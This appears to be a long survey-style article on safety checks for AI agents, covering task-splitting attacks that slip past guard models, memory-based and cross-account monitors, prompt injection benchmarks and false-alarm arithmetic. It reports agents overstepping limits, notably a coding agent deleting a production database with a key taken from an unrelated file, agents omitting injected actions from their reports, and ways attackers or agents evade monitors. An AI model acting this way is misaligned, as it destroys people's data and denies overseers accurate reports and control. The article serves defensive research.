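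The agents themselves did little to make up for this. When Claude Code ran Qwen3-Coder, 73.63% of the tasks ended in harm, as rated by a model that reviewed the full runs. Feng and colleagues had used the same combination to filter out candidate tasks that wouldn't run, which probably raises its harm rate, but rates for other models went as high as 82.9%. The surrounding software also made a large difference. One Qwen model caused harm in 58% of tasks in Claude Code and 75% in IFlow, another agent program.

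### Refusing the whole and doing the parts

Unlike AgentHazard, DecompBench also shows how the same agent treats the same task when it is given whole. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents this set of 253 harmful tasks, most of them set in workplace systems such as databases, messaging and cloud storage. Nearly half involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. A language model divided each task into three to nine parts, with an average of six.

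To confirm that the parts look harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues gave every part to three guard models that had played no role in writing the tasks. The guard models saw neither the original task nor the neighbouring parts, and they labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. On a sample of 150 parts, human labels agreed with the guard models 95% to 99% of the time. The human sample is the better evidence, given how much harm guard models miss in AgentHazard. The remaining 3% also matters more than it seems to. If each of six parts independently has a 3% chance of raising an alarm, a guard model would flag at least one part in

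1 − 0.97^6 = 17%

of the tasks.

Kothamasu and colleagues then tested seven agents, including ones built on recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six of the agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Fully completed, same six | At most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

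These agents had no real chance to notice the pattern, because the testers cleared their history after each part, as if the parts had come from different accounts. Only the changes to files and databases carried over. The results therefore don't show whether the models would fail if they could see the whole conversation. Even so, training a model to refuse harmful messages can't solve the problem, because almost none of these messages was harmful on its own.

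When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake in operating the software. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of the failures. Claude Opus 5 has so far completed fewer of these tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although one would expect more capable agents to complete more. After reading the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed Opus 5's result to overthinking.

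A check on a strong agent is still worth having, even though people can download weaker models with no safeguards. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its safety training removed, and it completed none of them, although it never refused.

### Monitors that reread the conversation

The obvious remedy is a check that reads everything so far. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed one in 2025, in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. A guard model that reads one message at a time computes a score f(mₜ) for message t. A cumulative monitor computes

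f(m₁, m₂, …, mₜ)

and raises an alarm at the first t for which the score reaches a threshold. Each time a user message or tool result arrives, the software adds it to the text, and a language model estimates how likely it is that the messages together serve a harmful goal.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared several monitor designs on 582 split harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, using tasks from Chen, Joshi and colleagues. A separate language model simulated the agent and the tool results. The table gives each monitor's highest recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. An alarm counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the tool call that achieves the user's goal.

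| What the monitor reads and judges | Model calls | AUC | Recall | Well-timed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 1 per agent message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, judging the latest action | 1 per agent message | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that a first model picks from the conversation | 2 per agent message | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| User messages and tool results so far (a prompt from Chen, Joshi and colleagues) | 1 per user message or tool result | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

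The first two rows give the fairest estimate of what memory is worth, since both monitors judge the agent's latest action and only one of them can see what came before. Memory cut the share of missed tasks from 22% to 6%. (Whether a monitor judges words or actions matters far more for prompt injection than it does here.)

A monitor without memory caught 78%, which is surprising because guard models flagged under 5% of first steps in AgentHazard. One reason is that the monitor judged every message the agent wrote, so it had many chances to catch the harm. In many of these runs, the agent also did something plainly harmful well before the end. The parts in this test were therefore easier to recognise as harmful than those in DecompBench, and memory probably helps more on tasks whose parts look less harmful.

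The last column is much less encouraging, and nearly all of the badly timed alarms came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that the monitor had often reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. They also chose the thresholds on the same runs they scored, which makes the shares in the table about 12 points too favorable on average. For a company, an early alarm is much better than a late one because it comes before any loss. But a reviewer will find a conversation in which nothing harmful has happened yet, and may reasonably let it continue.

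Rereading also costs more as the conversation grows. For n messages of equal length, a monitor that starts from the beginning each time reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

messages in total. For a run of 70 messages, about the length of one that Pramod and colleagues describe in detail, that is 2,485 messages, or roughly 35 times as many as a monitor that reads each one once. The real difference is smaller if the server saves its earlier computations, as Uber's request check does with the fixed part of its prompt. The monitor that works from quotations makes two calls each time but gives its second model much less to read, and its alarms were the best timed.

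### Linking evidence from different accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into parts and opens a new account for each. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary monitor caught nearly every cyberattack split up within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

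Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor with a memory that spans accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The software turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the most similar group of earlier requests. If no group is similar enough, it starts a new one.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests. The software adds up the highest scores in the group.
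4. If the total passes a threshold, or if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, a second model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

Several moderate scores can together trigger a review that none would trigger alone. The software compares each request with a summary of each group rather than with every past conversation, and it rarely runs the second model, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

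With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while blocking 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. The gain is modest and shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows, and attacks are presumably far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests, so the attacker may have taken many steps before then. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of the work.

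A company whose staff log in by name can detect a harmful task split across conversations more easily than a public service can, because it can link each person's conversations directly. It could still miss a task that someone divided between its own assistant and another company's.

### Harmless instructions to agents that use a computer

Memory would not help with an instruction that is entirely innocent. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 such instructions by hand for agents that operate a desktop computer. In 159 of the tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as on a fraudulent website. In the other 141, the agent creates the harm by following the instruction, for example by forwarding a document that turns out to contain passwords. They ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm, so the harm rates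 are higher than for a single attempt.

The open agents tested caused harm in more than 90% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48%. Both Claude models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but newer models aren't always more cautious in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates remain low.

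When the Claude models refused, it was almost always at the first step. After the fifth step, there were only one or two refusals per step. Ding and colleagues infer that safety training acts mainly when the model first sees the task, and that the model then focuses on carrying it out.

Some of this pattern could be a selection effect, since a careful model refuses immediately when the danger is visible on the first screen, leaving only the tasks where it is harder to see. But the records of the runs support the stronger reading. In one, Opus correctly identified a website as a sports betting and gambling site but still wrote a trading strategy guide. In others, the agent ran installation scripts without ever opening them. An agent that recognises a danger and carries on needs a second opinion on its judgment, but when the agent hasn't opened a file, the guardrail has to inspect the file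 itself.

Ding and colleagues tried two defences on 50 tasks where Opus had caused harm in all three runs. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt cut Opus's rate of harm from 100% to 50%, though some improvement was likely anyway because the tasks were chosen because Opus had failed them. The instruction had no effect on one of the open agents. MirrorGuard, which examines the screen and the agent's reasoning at every step, cut that agent's rate from 100% to 24%. Unlike the Claude models, it often refused at the second or third step, when new evidence tends to appear. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

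### When the agent's own software splits the request

The harm in a request can also become hard to see without an attacker hiding it. Many agent systems use one model to plan and another to operate the screen, and the second model receives only its next step. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73% of the tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when it operated the screen for a separate planner.

Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out for the planner. They ran Sonnet alone on these tasks again, with different versions of the instruction.

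| What Sonnet received | Tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All of the planner's parts, joined together | 79.1% |
| An instruction that Sonnet reconstructed from the parts | 86.1% |

They picked these 43 tasks because the two set-ups had behaved so differently on them, so the gap overstates the usual effect. Still, the second row shows that having all the parts in order didn't bring back the caution that the original sentence produced, so any check that sees only the parts may miss the harm. When the company's own software splits the request, it can easily fix this by passing the user's original words to the check along with each action.

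### How RoboSafe uses the surroundings

Robots make the role of circumstances easy to see. "Turn on the microwave" is a safe instruction if the microwave contains soup and a dangerous one if it contains a fork. *RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guardrail that tests each action against what the robot's camera shows. Before an action runs, the guardrail takes these steps:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects in view, with their state and relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp.
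2. The software finds the three most relevant cases in a store of earlier ones. It scores each case as label weight × (0.6 × similarity of the actions + 0.4 × similarity of the situations). The label weight stops harmless cases from crowding out dangerous ones simply because there are more of them.
3. With these cases as examples, the model explains whether the action is dangerous here and writes predicates about the scene, such as "the held object is not a knife, fork or hammer".
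4. Ordinary code tests the predicates and blocks the action if any of them indicates a danger.

At the start, the model also derives a second set of rules from the instruction, covering the order of events. One might require the robot to take the fork out before it turns on the microwave, and another to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to break such a rule, the guardrail inserts the missing action and then returns the robot to its original plan.

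The tests used three robot agents in a simulated home, all with GPT-4o as the planner. Without a guardrail, they refused an average of 2.33% of the instructions that were unsafe in context and carried out 84.11%. With RoboSafe, they refused 89.89% for the right reason and carried out 4.78%. These are the averages for several guardrails:

| Guardrail | Unsafe instructions carried out | Safe instructions completed |
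|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe, which asks a model whether each action could be harmful, blocks nearly as many unsafe instructions as RoboSafe, but it also blocks most safe household tasks. AgentSpec uses hand-written rules that rarely block safe tasks but let two thirds of the unsafe instructions through.

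These results are weaker evidence about hidden dangers than the phrase "unsafe in context" suggests. In some of the published examples, the hazard is clear from the instruction alone, such as putting a fork in the microwave and turning it on, or pouring water on a laptop. RoboSafe's first eight stored cases also came from the same benchmark as the test, though GuardAgent received eight examples from it too.

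The rules about the order of events brought a smaller improvement. On longer tasks, the share of safe plans rose from 10% to 36.67%, so nearly two thirds of the plans were still unsafe. *RoboSafe* also adds new cases to its store whenever their code runs without an error, so the guardrail can store a wrong rule and use it as an example for later decisions.

### Looking before deleting

For the disk-space request, a list of files with their sizes, dates and owners would serve the same purpose as RoboSafe's camera. A predicate could then be "another copy of this folder exists". But the list doesn't show whether a copy exists somewhere else, just as a camera can't show what is inside a closed microwave. The check needs permission to gather more information, for example by querying the backup system before any deletion. AGrail's file-conflict test already works like this on a small scale.

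Such look-ups can add little work because they are needed only before actions that are hard to reverse. If the look-up finds no other copy, or returns nothing, the check should treat the folder as irreplaceable and ask the user. The refusals in Ding and colleagues' tests suggest that the timing of a check matters as much as the information it uses. A check that runs only when the request arrives would look at the drive before anyone knows which folder the agent will choose.

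### Surveillance and suspicion

Remembering what people ask intrudes on them, while checking a drive for backups hardly does. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor "is a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". One worry is that someone keeps and reads more of what users write, and a separate one is that more innocent users come under suspicion.

The first worry seems weak within one conversation, because a cumulative monitor reads only what the agent has already read, and the user expects the agent to remember it. Linking conversations over weeks or across accounts goes further, and it is already happening. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess flagged accounts, including patterns of behaviour over time, and have only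 limited access to user data under confidentiality rules. An employer that reads its staff's requests has more power over them than a software company has over its customers, so it needs limits at least as strict.

The second worry is partly arithmetic. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 94 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct, which is too few to justify a company punishing or even questioning people.

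While testing their monitor, Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory too long and caused many false alarms. They reduced these by keeping only the most suspicious requests in memory. Grouping requests by similarity also means that one person's request may get a closer look because strangers asked for similar things. This would presumably affect security engineers most, because their normal work resembles an attack. Monitors that judge the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations with most models even when the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, but a security team might disagree because the user did ask for the harmful action.

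However, a monitor that remembers more can block fewer harmless conversations. When both were set to catch 85% of the attacks, Brown and colleagues' monitor blocked 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor blocked 9%. A monitor with less evidence has to act on weaker signs. Users may therefore have to choose between a monitor that stores more about them and one that wrongly blocks them more often.

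An alarm can also trigger a milder response than a block. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that follows a whole conversation and can let a message pass, ask about the user's purpose, limit the answer, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. In one example, a user alternates between asking about secretly reading someone's text messages and asking about ordinary parental controls. TrajSafe intervenes on the two secretive requests and lets the others pass, even after a secretive one.

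For an office assistant, it may be better to track sensitive data than each user's past requests. The split request does no damage until the colleague's home address leaves the company. If the staff directory labels home addresses as internal, and the label stays with the address as permissions do in CaMeL, a check on outgoing email can stop the last step without any record of the earlier requests. The check would work equally well if three different people had sent the three messages. It won't catch a harmful task that involves no sensitive data, but it covers many of the cases employers worry about most. If the user says there is a good reason to send the address, the assistant can check with that colleague.

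## What is missed when only actions or only replies are checked

A check on outgoing email can stop a home address from leaving the company because it runs before the email is sent. A reply check can read everything the agent did, but it runs after the last tool call and can't undo any of it.

### Holding back the final answer

*AgentDoG 1.5*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a reply check for agents that carry out long tasks in the background. While the agent works, a separate program copies each request, tool call and result into one record. When the agent has drafted its answer, the program holds the draft and sends it with the record to a small guard model. The guard model writes an analysis and then a verdict, and the user receives the answer only if the verdict is "safe".

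The paper places the check at the end for two reasons. Checking after each tool call would add a delay every time, and a long task can have hundreds of calls. Agent programs also differ in where they let developers insert a check, but the widely used ones allow it just before the reply.

The paper emphasizes that the guard model starts writing quickly, within about 0.3 seconds, but the verdict comes only after roughly 400 tokens of analysis, which takes about 9 seconds in total. Running it on each of 50 tool calls would add more than seven minutes. This is a good argument against using such a slow guard model inside the loop, but a weak one against checking tool calls at all, since Llama Guard 3 gave its verdicts in about 0.1 seconds in the same test.

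That test used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and included only cases where a check on the final reply could still judge and block the harm. The table shows how many unsafe replies got through.

| Type of case | Runs | No guardrail | Qwen3Guard, 4B | Llama Guard 3, 8B | AgentDoG, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial tasks | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Leaks of the agent's hidden instructions | 260 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 70 |
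| Private or dangerous content in the reply | 35 | 33 | 32 | 14 | 15 |

AgentDoG cut the number of unsafe replies from 151 to 88, and Llama Guard 3 cut it to 127. The best guard model therefore missed more than half of the unsafe replies, even though the test excluded cases that a reply check can't help with.

The paper doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless replies in this test. On ATBench, a separate set of 1,000 complete trajectories, the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG caught 80.3% of the unsafe runs and, based on its precision, wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe ones. Those safe runs are harder to classify than ordinary office work because many contain an attack that the agent handled correctly. Even so, a company should measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic before it lets this check withhold answers.

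In the financial cases, a run counts as unsafe if the reply indicates that the agent completed a harmful financial action. If the money has actually moved, blocking the reply only hides the transfer from the user. The paper acknowledges that its check can't fully prevent harm from earlier tool calls, and recommends adding selective checks on tool calls, limits on permissions and human approval for high-risk actions.

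A late alarm can still help a company find out what went wrong. A version of AgentDoG trained for diagnosis identified the source of the risk in 75% of unsafe ATBench runs and the type of harm in 63%, compared with 34% and 30% for GPT-5.4. It correctly named the agent's specific mistake in only 28%. AgentDoG was trained on this set of labels, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.4.

Reading the reply without the trajectory would be much worse. In 938 of the prompt-injection runs that Pramod and colleagues generated, the agent carries out the injected task, then completes the user's real task and reports only the real one. The reply therefore contains no sign of the injected task. This omission is artificial, because they instructed the model that wrote these runs to leave the injected task out, but a real agent could plausibly do the same.

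A developer who checks only actions will miss harm in the reply itself, such as the 109 leaks of hidden instructions in the AgentDoG test. An action check might have found no suspicious tool call to block, because an agent can disclose its instructions by writing them in its reply.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a test version of the software. It ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting some cloud storage. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to send one command to Railway, the cloud provider. The storage held the live database, and the command erased the backups too.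 The deletion took nine seconds, with no confirmation prompt from Railway's system.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later restored the data from its own disaster backups. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. In *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Nolan (2025) described a similar earlier accident, in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a database.

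When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying. Checking replies would have meant examining an explanation like this after the database was already gone. Checking the request probably wouldn't have helped either, because the agent was assigned routine work on a test version.

An action check might have stopped the deletion if it could see more than the command. Coding agents often delete test data, and a storage identifier may not show that customers depend on it. But nobody had asked for a deletion, and the key came from a file unrelated to the task. A reviewer who saw the request and the earlier steps could have blocked the command for those reasons, without knowing what the storage contained.

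### One email with two purposes

Suppose the office assistant emails this month's invoices to an outside accountant. This is ordinary work if the finance manager asked for it, but a leak if the instruction came from text that someone planted in a document. The recipient, message and attachments can be identical in both cases, so a check that sees only the tool call will misjudge one of the two emails, however capable its model is.

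Most harmful calls differ in some way from harmless ones, so this argument doesn't show how much an action check misses in practice. The October 2026 Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues gives the best available estimate.

### The harm window

The benchmark contains about 6,200 trajectories. Besides the split requests and their harmless counterparts, it includes 582 runs that mix harmless requests in with a split one, 1,644 in which the agent refuses partway through, and 2,828 that contain a prompt injection. To make the injection runs, Pramod and colleagues cut off recorded AgentDojo runs around the point where the agent reads the planted instruction and had a Gemma model write the rest. In about two thirds of these runs the agent obeys the instruction, and in the others it ignores the instruction and completes the user's task.

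To judge the timing of an alarm, they mark three points in each harmful run:

- E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself.
- O is the message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
- X is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out that goal.

The harm window runs from E to X, including both ends. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm falls inside the window. Pramod and colleagues illustrate this with a run of 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71:

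| Message | What the agent does | An alarm here counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email to trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it (E) | Well timed |
| 67 | Announces that it will send stolen financial data to an outsider (O) | Well timed |
| 68 | Sends the data (X) | Well timed |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

A reply check would act at message 71. For harm done through tool calls, it will always come after the window has closed.

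The start of the window is more debatable. Pramod and colleagues exclude the draft at message 14 because an unsent email harms nobody, and they worry that a monitor that stops an agent too readily will make the agent useless for independent work. But most companies would probably still want to know that their assistant was writing such an email. The timing scores are therefore best read as a measure of how precisely a monitor locates the harm, and they understate how often it warns in time.

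The median length of the window is 10 messages in split requests and 2 in prompt injections. In prompt injections, those two are the message in which the agent decides to obey and the tool call that follows, so a monitor has only one real opportunity to step in.

### Judging the words or the action

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups. The table compares four of them, all using Gemma as the monitor. The last two columns show results for prompt injection, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

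| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, split requests | AUC, prompt injection | Injections caught | Well-timed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, judging the action | 0.904 | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, judging its content | 0.960 | 0.521 | No usable threshold | None |
| Whole conversation, judging the current action | 0.952 | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
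| Quotations from the conversation, judging the agent | 0.953 | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judges content is the best of the four on split requests but no better than chance on injections. Because every injection run in the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the harmless runs in which the agent ignores it, the monitor finds malicious content in harmful and harmless runs alike. It gave 63% of the harmless runs the maximum score, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below that.

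The test measures whether this monitor can tell an agent that obeys a planted instruction from one that doesn't. Every harmless run also contains a planted instruction, so the result doesn't show that the monitor fails to recognise them. A company might well want to know about every planted instruction, but if the guardrail stopped the run each time, anyone able to email the assistant could stop its work.

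As with split requests, a monitor that judges actions does better when it can see the conversation. Context cut the share of missed injections from 18.5% to 0.3% (first and third rows). But the conversation includes earlier tool results as well as the request, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the request alone.

The first row may also overstate how well a check that sees only tool calls would work. The monitor also reads the agent's written announcements, and Pramod and colleagues kept an injection run only if the agent's first step towards the injected task named the target or stated that it was following the planted instruction. An agent that makes the call without comment would give a monitor less evidence.

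Reading the whole conversation raised the AUC on injections for eight of the nine models that ran both set-ups. With Qwen3.5 27B, for example, it rose from 0.918 to 0.984. The exception was the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, where it fell from 0.848 to 0.814. This matters mainly to companies that want a very small and cheap monitor.

Guard models trained for content moderation share the content monitor's weakness, though it is less severe. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 on split requests and 0.803 on injections, while Qwen3Guard had 0.897 and 0.634. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's own policy made no difference on injections. Pramod and colleagues explain that none of the categories describes an assistant acting on an instruction its user never gave.

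On split requests, the monitor that works from quotations had the best timing, with about half of its first alarms inside the window. When its threshold was fixed in advance instead of chosen on the test runs, its first alarm was well timed in 38% of harmful runs, too early in 52% and too late in 2%. It gave no alarm in the other 8%. The alarm therefore came before or at the tool call that achieved the attacker's goal in 90% of harmful runs.

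### When the agent refuses

The 1,644 refusal runs test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does or to how the conversation sounds. Each copies a harmful run up to a point, then ends with the agent refusing to continue.

When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judge actions raised alarms in 28% to 48% of runs with most models. This was almost always because earlier preparatory steps, such as drafting a document, had already pushed the suspicion score over the threshold. The monitor that judges content flagged 82% to 99% of these runs with nearly every model, and with most models it gave the refusal message itself an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. This monitor apparently treats an agent's explanation that a request looks like fraud as further evidence of fraud.

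The action monitor does seem to distinguish harmful steps from refusals. When Pramod and colleagues compared the two at the same point in the agent's work, the Gemma monitor gave the harmful step a higher score in 561 of 582 pairs, and the other 21 were ties. But a company whose well-trained agent refuses many bad requests by itself should still expect alarms about harm that was never going to happen.

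### Synthetic runs and machine-made labels

A single Gemma model wrote the agent's side of every run in the benchmark, except for the recorded openings of the injection runs. It also made up the tool results for split requests and served as the main monitor. Other monitor models gave a similar ranking, which makes it less likely that the ranking came from Gemma recognising its own writing. Real agents may still behave differently from the simulated one.

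The timing labels are less reliable. Claude Opus 5 labelled where the first harmful action occurred in each split request, without human annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the runs and chose the same message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs. These 105 runs are excluded from the timing scores but still count as harmful in the AUC.

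The benchmark also provides little evidence about determined attackers, as Pramod and colleagues acknowledge. In another test they cite, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of 40 attacks, though the attacker in that test was the agent itself, which had designed its actions to avoid detection.

None of the 17 monitors checks replies, so the benchmark doesn't directly compare action checks with reply checks. The argument against relying on a reply check is about when it runs, which a better guard model can't change. For tool calls, the evidence fairly clearly favours a check that judges the action together with the request and earlier steps over one that judges the action alone or only the words.

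### When the record itself is wrong

Even an action check with full context depends on the context being true. In *PIPES*, Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) tested an action check against an outside attacker who could put false information into the results that an agent's tools return. The check received the user's request, the recent history and the proposed call. The attacker had up to ten attempts and could read the check's reasoning, so the attack success rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary use.

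| Agent and test set | No guardrail | Action check | Screening of tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, deliveries, local services and travel | 89% | 39% | 3% |
| Gemma 4, shopping, GitHub and daily life | 80% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, deliveries, local services and travel | 36% | 28% | 2% |

These figures are the average shares of attacks that succeeded. The action check did very well in the second row and poorly in the other two, probably because the attackers' goals in the first and third rows were variations on the user's own task, such as ordering from a different restaurant. If the agent has read that this restaurant has the best rating, the order follows from both the request and the record, so the check has no basis for flagging it.

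The last column shows Kariyappa and colleagues' proposed method, which screens tool results before the agent reads them. It removes text that doesn't belong in that part of the result or that contradicts a more trusted source. The agents completed about as many harmless tasks with this screening as without it. With the action check, the Gemma agent's completion rate fell from 95% to 70% on both shopping and GitHub tasks, though each set had only 20 tasks.

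Screening doesn't establish that a statement is true. Suppose a genuine supplier sends an invoice with an old bank account number. Invoices should contain account numbers, and this one comes from the right source, so it could pass the screening. The payment would then match the request and the history, so it could pass the action check too. Only a comparison with the company's own payment records would reveal the mistake.

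### What a request check still adds

An action check that reads the request can catch much of what a request check would. It can recognise the phishing request at the first tool call and stop the agent. But it may let that call through, because the call might only look up customers' addresses, which is harmless in itself. A request check can stop the job before the agent touches any customer data.

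A request check also needs only one model call per request, while an action check on a long task may need dozens. It works even if the agent would have answered without using any tools.

The table compares checks at the four places, assuming that each receives everything available at that point.

| Where the check sits | What it sees | What it misses | Can it still prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
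| Request | The user's messages so far | Planted instructions, and dangers the agent discovers later, such as the only backup | Yes, before any step runs, if the agent waits for the verdict |
| Plan | The request, the history and the agent's account of its next steps | Differences between the plan and the actual calls, and results that tools have yet to return | Yes, and the agent can easily plan again |
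| Tool call | The exact call, the request and the history | False information in the history, and harm in the final answer (without the request, it also misses the purpose of the call) | Yes for this call, but not for earlier ones |
| Reply | The full trajectory and the draft answer | Facts that no tool returned, and false information in the record | Only harm that the answer itself would cause |

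## False alarms, delay and the combination of several checks

A developer might reasonably put a check at every point in the agent loop, because a check at any single point misses some unsafe cases. Each check also blocks some harmless work and takes some time, and these false alarms and delays add up over a long agent run.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a company's assistants receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The request check has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

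| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags are correct, or about 4.5%. Perfect recall would raise that share only to 4.8%. For about half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%. Few published tests could confirm a rate that low, because doing so with reasonable confidence takes about 3,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm.

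Whether 20,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the company handles them. It may barely notice them if a user only has to answer one extra question each time, but if a security officer spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 700 hours.

### Thirty checks in one run

An action check gets many chances to be wrong about the same job. With a false-positive rate of 1% per tool call and 30 calls in a run, the share of harmless runs that it interrupts is

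1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a check that misunderstands a job is likely to flag several of its steps. In the most extreme case, all the false alarms would fall in 1% of the runs and the other 99% would finish undisturbed.

The same arithmetic makes some reported successes hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured on its own staff's work, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm. We can't conclude much from the Gusto figure without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

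An interruption matters less if the agent can recover from it. In auto mode, a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested a similar response with three checks that run together before each tool call and look for invalid arguments, skipped steps and irrelevant calls. If a check fails, the agent receives a correction and tries again. After two failed retries, the software blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks fixed 30 of 151 tasks that it had failed and caused it to fail 2 of 429 that it had completed.

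The second result, which Naik and colleagues call a false-positive rate of 0.5%, counts spoiled tasks rather than false alarms. The checks may have flagged many more correct calls from which the agent recovered. They also look for clumsy tool use rather than harm, so a similar check for fraud or data leaks could do worse.

### When two checks miss the same things

Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of the harmful cases and flag 2% of the harmless ones.

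| Arrangement | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 2% |
| Either check can stop the action, independent errors | 1% | 3.96% |
| Either check can stop the action, but the second misses half of what the first missed | 5% | 2% to 4% |
| Both checks must agree to stop it, independent errors | 19% | 0.04% |

The 1% in the second row is the usual argument for layering checks, but it holds only if the checks' errors are independent. Two guard models that read the instruction "free up disk space" will both find it harmless, even if they were trained differently. A second check adds more if it has other information, such as the date of the last backup.

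A test commissioned by Anthropic suggests that the errors of an agent and its reviewer can be far from independent. Planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts without a reviewer and in 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer had denied 99.3% of the actions that injections caused. If it had done equally well on the attacks that fooled the agent in the commissioned test, only about 0.1% of attempts would have succeeded. The tests differ in other ways, and OpenAI has since released a newer reviewer. Still, an attack that fools the agent is plausibly also unusually good at fooling the reviewer.

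None of the attacks in this test succeeded against Claude models running auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models without it.

### An audit of a layered defence

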